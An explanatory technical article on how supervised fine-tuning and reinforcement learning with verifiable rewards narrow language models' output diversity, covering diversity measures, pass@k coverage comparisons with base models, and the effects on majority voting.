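# What language models lose when training narrows their outputs: costs for sampling at inference, later training and calibration

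## What does it mean for a model's outputs to lose diversity?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or a fragment of one), the probability that it comes next. To answer a question, a program randomly draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore produce different answers. This means the model defines a probability distribution over whole answers, and each run takes one sample from it. A model loses diversity when that distribution narrows and repeated samples become more alike. Many methods for improving a model's results, both in use and in further training, rely on samples that differ.

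A reasoning model writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer, and developers build one in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, which for reasoning models are often chains of reasoning written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers problems whose solutions a program can check, and training makes answers that pass more likely and answers that fail less likely. Each complete answer sampled during this training is called a rollout. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of rollouts for each problem, often 8 or 16, and scores each rollout by how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

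In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how the output diversity of the open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models changed at each stage of training. The developers pretrained the base model on about 6 trillion tokens. They then trained the reasoning version in three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, direct preference optimization (DPO) on some 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Across 15 tasks, SFT alone removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning, and the two later stages changed little. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93%. In this family, then, SFT narrowed the outputs much more than reinforcement learning did.

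Reinforcement learning itself tends to narrow a model's outputs, because it can reward only what it has sampled. Suppose a problem has two valid solutions, which the model produces with probabilities of 30% and 2%. In eight rollouts, the common solution appears at least once 94% of the time and the rare one 15% of the time, so most updates raise the first and let the second shrink. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this selection bias. The paper also describes a reinforcement bias, in which each correct solution would gain probability in proportion to what it already had, even if training had access to all of them. Proportional growth alone would keep the ratio between the two solutions fixed, but when rollouts miss the rare solution, the ratio shifts toward the common one, and the next round samples from the shifted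 distribution. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle that continues after the total probability of a correct answer has stopped growing. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified setting that such a cycle can end in a single strategy.

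### Four kinds of variety

Researchers use the word "diversity" for at least four different properties: variety of final answers, variety of method, variety of wording, and token-level entropy. Suppose a model answers a geometry problem four times and gets 12 each time. The final answers don't vary, but two of the solutions may use coordinates and two similar triangles, and all four may be worded differently. Token-level entropy, also called policy entropy, is calculated from the model's next-token probabilities rather than from the finished text. At each position, one computes −Σ p log p over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens, then averages over the answer. The result is zero if a single token always has all the probability, and it rises as the probability is spread more evenly across tokens.

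Token entropy is easy to record during training, so researchers often use it in place of the other three, but a stable token entropy does not establish that the answers have stayed varied. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) drew 32 answers per question on mathematics benchmarks. They calculated entropy over the tokens and over the final answers, using the share of the 32 samples that ended in each answer. ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had gone through an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, had a token entropy of 0.52, against 0.44 for the distilled model from which it started. Its answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, while average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. In DAPO-32B, a larger model, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Three other trained models lost entropy at both levels.

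Two papers from late 2026 explain how the measures can disagree. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that correctness is a property of a whole solution, so a model can keep its token entropy high by varying plausible words in solutions that turn out to be invalid. Entropy over whole answers has a related flaw. Wrong solutions vastly outnumber right ones, so most of the measured spread can be among wrong solutions. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) supports this with results from six training objectives and two model sizes. Failed answers kept higher token entropy than successful ones, while the range of distinct correct solutions shrank in every trained model for which the data allowed an estimate. A language model judged which solutions were valid and distinct, so some of those judgments may be wrong.

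Token entropy closely follows the variety of a model's wording. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and the variety of its five-word sequences rose and fell together during training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 over four settings. But wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. On a creative-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the lexical variety of the Olmo 3 reasoning model's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale with training, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

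Variety of method is the hardest of the four to measure. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, call it approach-level diversity and distinguish it from surface-level diversity in wording, notation and layout. By their definition, two correct solutions differ in approach if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or take a different viewpoint, such as using coordinates instead of classical geometry. Seventeen annotators judged 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 competition problems. Two annotators judged each pair, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs. The usual automatic measures matched these judgments poorly. Both the overlap of two-word sequences and the distance between embeddings (vectors a neural network computes to represent meaning) sometimes gave a higher diversity score to a pair that shared one method than to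 a pair that used two.

Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their method, including restated conditions, common setup and the format of the answer. This overlap came to 61% in the median problem, and it obscures the text that reflects the approach, which can make different methods look alike. Paraphrase causes the opposite error. Local changes such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 were enough to push solutions with the same method further apart than solutions with different ones.

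To work at a larger scale, Lee and colleagues had a language model sort correct solutions into groups by approach. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, and differed from them on only 2 of the 64 pairs on which the annotators all agreed. They then used the model's groupings as the standard for testing five diversity measures, including one that counts distinct equations and one that compares solutions step by step. All five could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two. They were much worse at distinguishing two from three, or three from four, which are the distinctions needed to follow a gradual decline.

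A study's findings therefore depend on which measure of diversity it uses. After GRPO training, the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 2.30 to 1.79. A training method that also rewarded varied wording maintained textual variety, but the average number of approaches fell further, to 1.52. Four fifths of the textual variety gained late in that run came from pairs of solutions that shared an approach. The evidence covers only mathematics and trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. What counts as the same approach is also clearer in some areas of mathematics than in others, with annotators agreeing on 91% of the algebra pairs but 67% of those from geometry and from counting and probability.

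A model also loses diversity when it stops giving a variety of wrong answers, which is an improvement. To separate this effect from other losses, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct outputs only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained, compared with 38% on a set of short programming tasks. A total figure for lost diversity therefore doesn't show how much of the lost variety was useful.

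### Counting successes over many attempts

A different family of measures ignores how the samples differ and asks how often they succeed. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, then pass@1 is p. Pass@k, or coverage, is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score is the average of this over its problems. Three programming problems in Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, show the range: one sample solved them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples the first two are practically certain, and the third has a 39% chance. Over the whole benchmark Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

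The formula approaches 1 quickly as k grows. At p = 1/8, Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that pass@256 falls short of 1 by only about one part in 10^15. For large k, the average over a benchmark therefore depends almost entirely on the problems the model hardly ever solves, and it can fall while ordinary accuracy (pass@1) stays the same. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth epoch and the last, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

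Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate. Putting the observed rate c/n into the formula gives a result that is too low on average, because the formula is curved in p. The standard remedy, from the Codex paper, is to ask what fraction of all possible groups of k samples out of the n would contain a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a. With 16 samples, one of them correct, the estimate of pass@8 is 50%, because a random 8 of the 16 samples include the correct one half the time. The naive formula gives 40%. The correction matters most when k is close to n.

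Pass@k counts a correct answer among the samples even if no one could have picked it out, but in practice a system has to return one answer. Majority voting, or self-consistency, returns the most common final answer among the samples. It needs no checker, only answers that a program can compare. Best-of-n returns whichever of n samples a scoring model or checker rates highest. With a perfect checker, its success rate equals pass@n, and with a weaker one the rate is lower. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. When it generated 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the unit tests for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the sample to which the model had given the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%.

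### A worked example with two questions

Two hypothetical questions show how these measures can give conflicting results for the same model. The base model's most frequent answer is right for question 1 and wrong for question 2. Training then concentrates each question's answer distribution on its most frequent answer.

| | Question 1, right answer | Question 1, wrong answers | Question 2, right answer | Question 2, wrong answers |
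|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 30% | 45%, 25% |
| Narrowed model | 98% | 2% in total | 1% | 98%, 1% |

Narrowing raises average pass@1, the usual measure of single-answer accuracy, from 35% to 49.5%. The score from a vote over many samples stays at 50%, because the vote gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong both before and after narrowing. Pass@16 falls from 99.8% to about 57%. The base model is already ahead at two samples, with a pass@2 of 57.5% against 51%. The probability of failing question 2 sixteen times in a row is 0.7^16, or 0.3%, for the base model and 0.99^16, or 85%, for the narrowed model. The narrowed model would need 568 attempts at question 2 to match the base model's sixteen.

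The narrowed model's single-sample accuracy is just under the base model's voting score because narrowing and voting favor the same answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) treats narrowing as raising each answer's probability to a power α greater than 1, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α to 10 gives roughly the figures in the table: 99.7% for the right answer to question 1, and 1.7% for the right answer to question 2. As α grows, all the probability moves to the most probable answer, which is the one a large vote would return. One sample from a heavily narrowed model is therefore about as accurate as a large vote by the model before narrowing, and it takes much less computation.

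Question 2 represents either a question outside the training set, to which the narrowing has carried over, or training without a trustworthy check. If the question had been among the training problems of an RLVR run, a reliable checker would have penalised the frequent wrong answer, and the right one, at 30%, would have appeared in most groups of eight rollouts. Gai and colleagues derive that training flattens the distribution over wrong answers, because the most common errors receive the heaviest penalties. The effect of training without a trustworthy check is well documented. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tracked individual problems while a model trained on rewards it generated itself. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. The preference changed on the few others, with switches both to and from the right answer.

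A milder form of the same pattern appears after ordinary RLVR. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions of a science and mathematics benchmark by how often a 7-billion-parameter model answered them correctly. After training, more questions had accuracy near 100% and fewer had accuracy of 10% or 20%, as with question 1, but more also had accuracy of exactly zero.

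But training can do more than narrow a model's outputs. Concentrating probability on existing answers cannot, on average, turn a wrong majority answer into a right one. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this fact as a test on a 4-billion-parameter model trained without answer labels. After training, more majority answers had changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong on every benchmark, though the number of changes on each was small. The model also solved some problems that it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts.

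## Do reasoning models solve fewer problems than their base models when given many attempts?

A model trained with ordinary RLVR usually solves more problems than its base model on the first attempt, but fewer when each gets tens or hundreds of attempts. The shortfall ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to about 18 points. Several newer training methods avoid it.

Researchers make this comparison with pass@k because no method that draws k samples and returns one of them can score higher. If training lowers pass@k, it lowers the score a perfect checker could reach, though voting among the samples can still give better results than before.

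The pattern predates reasoning models. According to Dang and colleagues, Cobbe and colleagues saw it in 2021 when they fine-tuned models on grade-school word problems. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@k began to fall early in training.

### The comparison that started the debate

Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions that another project had trained from them. That project used GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. It did no supervised fine-tuning first, so any difference was due to the reinforcement learning. The six test sets ranged from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 30 problems a year.

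Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Sampling used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. Each model generated 128 answers per problem on most test sets and 1,024 on the small competition sets.

With one sample, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and then took the lead on every test set. The clearest gap was on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, where the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. Two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, led by nearly 30% on AIME 2024 with one sample but fell behind with many. The pattern was the same in programming and visual mathematics, though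 the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

The trained models failed on some problems that their starting models had solved, and they solved almost no new ones. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and one other.

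Yue and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion, that the training adds no reasoning the base model could not already produce. They supported this by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as it predicted its own more typical solutions. That test covered only two problems, so it is weak evidence for such a general claim.

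Their results over the course of training are less often cited, and they show how much depends on when training stops. These figures are for a 7-billion-parameter model on held-out competition problems:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in accuracy and lowered coverage by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4 points. Models trained with three other algorithms (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) scored between 69.2% and 69.7% at k = 256, about the same as the base model. On an easier test set, MATH500, the GRPO model was a point ahead of the base model after 150 steps and fell behind it only later. At k = 256, then, the loss of coverage results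 more from long training than from reinforcement learning itself.

Lower entropy accounts for part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling more randomly evidently does not restore the particular solutions that training has made rare.

### Problems lost and problems gained

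Wu and colleagues counted individual problems, because gains on some problems can offset losses on others in an average. They gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem, depending on the test set, on mathematics, science, programming, factual questions and logic puzzles. They compared each model with the one from which its reinforcement learning started. For ProRL and the two 7-billion-parameter models, that starting model was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and already a reasoning model, so their counts leave out anything lost in earlier fine-tuning.

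| Trained model | Both solved | Only the starting model solved | Only the trained model solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B (version 2) | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. ProRL lost about 7% of the problems that its starting model could solve. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 28 of 30 and ProRL solved 25. ProRL's gains came mainly outside mathematics, for example in puzzles about dice or grid patterns. The two 14-billion-parameter models lost under 1%, but the models also differed in developer, training data and starting point, so the table doesn't establish that greater size reduces the loss.

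Chance inflates the two middle columns. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, it will fail all 8,192 attempts in 37% of runs. Two runs of the same unchanged model would therefore give different results on many such problems, which would appear as "losses" and "gains". But chance is equally likely to add to either column, so it could explain 23 losses against 16 gains, but not 175 against 48.

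*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how well the base model handles them, from easily solved to out of reach, and attributes the fall in pass@k to the problems at the boundary, which the base model solves only rarely. On these problems, training can make the model favor a different line of solution and stop producing the rare correct one. These are also the problems where drawing many samples helps most, since a few samples are enough for the easy ones.

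### Why accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Dang and colleagues observed the same split during supervised fine-tuning and gave a mathematical account of it. They trained Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems, and drew 100 answers per test problem from successive checkpoints. Pass@1 kept rising with training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. The effect was milder when they fine-tuned an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on 114,000 questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Pass@16 and pass@32 rose more slowly than before but did not fall.

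Their account starts from the fact that a benchmark score averages over problems of different difficulty. Let p be the probability that the model solves a given problem in one attempt, and let E stand for the average over all problems. Then

E[pass@k] ≤ 1 − ( (E[1 − p])² + Var(p) )^(k/2)

The first term inside the brackets is the square of the average error rate. The second is the variance of p, which measures how unevenly success is spread across problems. If either grows, the upper bound on pass@k falls.

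The proof takes three steps:

1. By definition, the average pass@k is 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], and (1 − p)^k can be rewritten as ((1 − p)²)^(k/2).
2. For k of 2 or more, the function x^(k/2) is convex, meaning that it curves upward. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Hence E[(1 − p)^k] ≥ (E[(1 − p)²])^(k/2).
3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, and 1 − p has the same variance as p. Replacing E[(1 − p)²] by that sum gives the bound.

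The two sides are equal at k = 2, so the two-question example from the previous section is easy to check. The base model solved the questions with probabilities of 40% and 30%, so its squared average error is 0.4225 and its variance is 0.0025, for a total of 0.425. The narrowed model solved them with probabilities of 98% and 1%, so its squared average error is 0.255 and its variance is 0.235, for a total of 0.490. The squared average error fell by about 0.17, but the variance rose by about 0.23, so pass@2 dropped from 57.5% to 51%.

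Narrowing raises the variance because it puts nearly all of a problem's probability on one answer, so p is close to 1 if that answer is right and close to 0 if it is wrong. Dang and colleagues saw this in Gemma's results on GSM8K, where the average error fell during fine-tuning while more and more problems had p near 0 or 1. In the extreme case every p is exactly 0 or 1, so further samples solve no more problems and pass@k equals pass@1 for every k.

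The bound explains the direction of the effect better than its size, because it becomes loose as k grows. For the narrowed model in the example, it allows a pass@16 of up to 99.7%, but the true value is about 57%. With many samples, pass@k depends almost entirely on how many problems have a p close to zero, which the variance does not measure.

### Training on problems the model can already solve

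A reinforcement learning run spends most of its updates on problems where further improvement barely raises pass@k at large k, which Chen and colleagues call overtraining. If p is the probability that a single attempt solves a problem, a small increase in p raises pass@k at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, that rate is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and 0.0005 when p is 5%. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the natural estimate of p is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1.

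One success can be luck. A problem with a p of 1% has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight rollouts, and its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. Chen and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty by making a Bayesian estimate for each possible number of successes, from zero to eight. About 97% of the total potential was in the case with no successes.

In their 20-epoch run on about 7,500 problems, pass@1 stayed flat after the fifth epoch while pass@256 fell. The share of problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight rose from 16% to 64%, so by the end most of the training was on problems that the model almost always solved.

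Chen and colleagues' most important result concerns the stronger claim by Yue and colleagues. After each training epoch, Chen's group retested the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them, mostly early in training, but as training continued it stopped solving a larger number of problems that the base model could solve. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems.

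An experiment confirmed that the choice of training problems matters. When the model was trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and higher success rates tended to bring larger drops. The model can learn from failures alone in this setup because each failed rollout has a reward of −1, so training makes the failed answers less likely and shifts probability to answers not yet tried. With standard GRPO, the model would learn nothing from such a group, because every rollout's reward equals the group's average.

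A training method built on this idea kept pass@256 at or above the base model's on all four test sets. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. Its pass@1 was about two points lower than GRPO's on two of the other sets. The experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger runs waste as many updates.

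### Does the base model reason or guess?

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as solved problems. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. A base model that writes varied nonsense could therefore look more capable than a trained model that reasons its way to the same wrong answer each time.

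Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck is most likely. On GSM8K, each model solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed the problems that a model could guess without reasoning, which left 18. The base model solved seven of these in under 5% of attempts. Leaving out one unclear case, it had valid reasoning for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. The base model's rare successes were thus about as sound as the trained model's, though the AIME sample is tiny.

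In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with a larger, automated check. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of reasoning are correct. Another language model judged each chain several times, and the researchers read some of the disputed cases. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-32B, which is the same model after RLVR. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorized because they appeared after its training data ended.

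Guessing therefore explains a good part of the base models' lead on AIME, at least for this pair, but not the rest of the evidence. On MATH500 and another competition set, the gap was small even under the stricter measure, because the base model solved nearly everything with sound reasoning. The trained model showed no advantage on Minerva, where many answers are formulas or free-form quantities, so they are hard to guess. Yue and colleagues measured their 9-point gap on Minerva too. Wen and colleagues suspect that the cause is a mismatch between Minerva's physics questions and DAPO's training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers. If so, the training failed to help on unfamiliar questions, and it may still have narrowed coverage there.

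Programming offers a cleaner test, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, but the evidence conflicts. Yue and colleagues found the usual crossover with two trained coding models. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron 7B stayed ahead of its distilled starting model with up to 1,024 attempts on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. They tested Skywork-OR1 on the latest version, where it and its starting model differed at large k only on medium and hard problems. In a broader count by Wu and colleagues, both AceReason-Nemotron 7B and Skywork-OR1 lost more problems than they gained. Evidently, a model can solve a wider range of problems in the field its training concentrated on and lose some elsewhere.

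The way a program extracts answers also affects the comparison. Base models often put a correct result in the wrong place or format. Chen and colleagues accepted a response if any of its boxed expressions matched the right answer, and this raised the base model's scores on every test set. A strict format check makes the gain from reinforcement learning look larger than it is and increases the number of attempts the base model needs to overtake the reasoning model.

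### How many attempts until the base model leads?

A loss that appears only after a thousand attempts would matter little in practice. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested four reasoning models with up to ten attempts and found no consistent loss of coverage. Three of them were made by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The fourth was fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and its gains of about 10 to 13 points with ten attempts probably reflect what it learned from that stronger model.

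Hochlehnert and colleagues' figures for the three reinforcement learning models fit a later crossover quite well. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's lead over its base model shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. On another competition set, a lead of 6.1 points became a deficit of 1.7. They write that pass@k fell only where pass@1 fell too, but three of their own results, including this one, contradict that. Still, none of these deficits is reliable evidence of a loss. On a test with 30 problems, each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the same model's accuracy varied by 5 to 15 points between runs with different random seeds. The study neither confirms nor refutes a crossover beyond ten attempts.

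In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the crossover came after few attempts. The table gives pass@k for their 7-billion-parameter base model and for the same model after GRPO.

| Attempts (k) | MATH500, base | MATH500, GRPO | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.7% | 11.4% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% | 20.9% | 22.6% |
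| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

On MATH500, the base model solved more problems than the reasoning model from eight attempts onward. On AIME 2025, the two solved equally many at 16 attempts, and the final gap was two problems. The two correct base-model solutions to AIME problems that Yue and colleagues printed were each about 1,000 tokens long, so 128 attempts of that length would use about 130,000 tokens. That is a modest amount of computation for a bug fix or a proof, but a large one for a chatbot's reply to an everyday question.

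A reliable checker is the harder condition to meet. Unit tests and formal proof checkers qualify, but most other uses of language models have nothing equivalent. With a checker, one GRPO sample on MATH500 was worth slightly more than two base-model samples, so a user who can test every attempt gains little from this training and loses coverage at larger k. The trained model's higher pass@1 matters much more when the user has no checker to pick out the base model's rare correct answers.

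### Training methods that raise coverage

Ordinary RLVR struggles with problems that the model never solves, because a group of failed rollouts gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address this by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher. Each of their three training rounds begins with up to 256 attempts at every training problem, and the results are used to sort the problems by how many attempts a first success takes. The teacher then writes solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model can solve, and the model learns from these by supervised fine-tuning. GRPO then trains the model on problems of suitable difficulty.

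Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three test sets, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points compared with the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350 because 38 cases that had been solvable before no longer were.

These gains call for some caution. One of the five models was a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, built for this kind of problem, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256, which is implausibly low. Something in the test conditions, possibly the permitted answer length or the format, must have kept the model from solving many problems it could otherwise solve, and part of the improvement may come from learning to meet those conditions. The effect of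 ordinary RLVR also varied widely. It raised pass@256 in seven of the 15 combinations of model and test set, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in two. The largest fall was 18 points, for Llama on MATH500.

Cai and colleagues did not show that reinforcement learning alone can extend what a model solves, because their training also used a teacher's solutions, and distillation from a stronger model is already known to widen coverage. *CurveRL* (2026) is better evidence that it can, because its method works by changing how much weight each training problem receives. On two Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, GRPO training lowered performance below the base model's, to varying degrees, when many attempts were allowed. CurveRL stayed above the base models in nine of ten comparisons, with up to 1,024 attempts for the smaller model and 512 for the larger.

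Outside mathematics, even ordinary reinforcement learning can leave coverage intact. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested factual recall on three sets of trivia questions. The trained models were well ahead with up to 64 attempts, but the gap had narrowed by 256. The paper interprets this as evidence that training makes hard-to-recall knowledge easier to retrieve without adding new facts. Yue and colleagues describe the same mechanism, but here the starting model needed far more attempts to catch up.

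Agents that use tools showed the reverse of the usual pattern, but in only one category of tasks. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent scored 33.5% with one attempt, slightly below the base agent's 36.3%. It overtook the base agent at about four attempts, though it led by only 4 points with 64 attempts. A likely reason is that an agent receives new information at every step, so training can teach it a sequence of searches that the base agent would hardly ever complete.

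### Larger and more capable models

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current commercial systems. In the slides for their NeurIPS 2025 talk, Yue and colleagues listed models of up to 72 billion parameters and added a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a Mistral model whose reasoning training was purely RLVR. They described the model as close to the frontier at the time and reported that its pass@k did not surpass its base model's at large k. The text of the slides includes no numbers for this test.

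Outsiders can't easily make this comparison for the leading closed models, because their developers don't offer access to the versions from before reinforcement learning. These developers train for much longer than the academic experiments did, and in the runs by Yue and by Chen and colleagues, longer training on a fixed set of problems led to larger losses. But the developers also have far more problems to train on, including many that the model rarely solves, which are the ones that can still raise coverage.

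## Does majority voting still help after the outputs narrow?

Majority voting still adds several percentage points, sometimes more than ten, to the accuracy of many reasoning models on hard problems. It adds almost nothing where a single answer is already right nearly every time. Losing the gain from voting usually doesn't matter in those cases, because a single answer from the trained model is more accurate than a majority vote from the model it started from. Narrowing does harm when it makes a wrong answer the most common one, or when voting with the trained model is less accurate than voting with the original model.

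### What a vote needs

A majority vote counts only final answers, not the reasoning behind them. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) gives two conditions under which the vote succeeds as the number of samples grows. A program must be able to group and count the answers, which rules out open-ended writing, and the correct group must be more probable than any other group. The correct answer can therefore win with far less than half of the samples.

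How many samples it takes depends on the lead over the strongest rival. Let p be the probability of the right answer and q the probability of the most common wrong one. After n samples, the chance that the right answer has not finished ahead of that rival is at most

(1 − (√p − √q)²)^n

The bound comes from scoring each sample +1 if it is right, −1 if it gives the rival answer and 0 otherwise, then adding the scores to get S. The right answer fails to lead only if S is zero or less. When that happens, e^(−tS) is at least 1 for any positive t, so the probability of failure cannot exceed the average of e^(−tS). The bound uses the t that minimizes this average. With p at 35% and q at 10%, 64 samples bring it below 1%. If q is 30% instead, the same guarantee takes about 2,400 samples, even though the model is just as accurate on a single attempt.

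With enough samples, a majority vote's score is the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common. The gain from voting is that share minus the average accuracy of a single answer. If a single answer to a problem is right with probability p, voting adds 1 − p when the right answer is the most common and subtracts p when a wrong answer is. In the two-question example above, voting added 60 points to the base model's score on question 1 and subtracted 30 on question 2, for an average gain of 15. For the narrowed model, voting added 2 points on question 1 and subtracted 1 on question 2, so both models scored 50% with voting.

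Majority voting therefore needs wrong answers to be scattered, but the correct solutions can all use the same method. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 40% of the time, always by the same method, and spreads the other 60% over thirty different wrong answers. The vote will almost always be right. If the model used five valid methods for its 40% but gave one wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over many samples would pick that wrong answer. Varied methods can still help indirectly, because a model that always uses the same method may repeat the same mistake.

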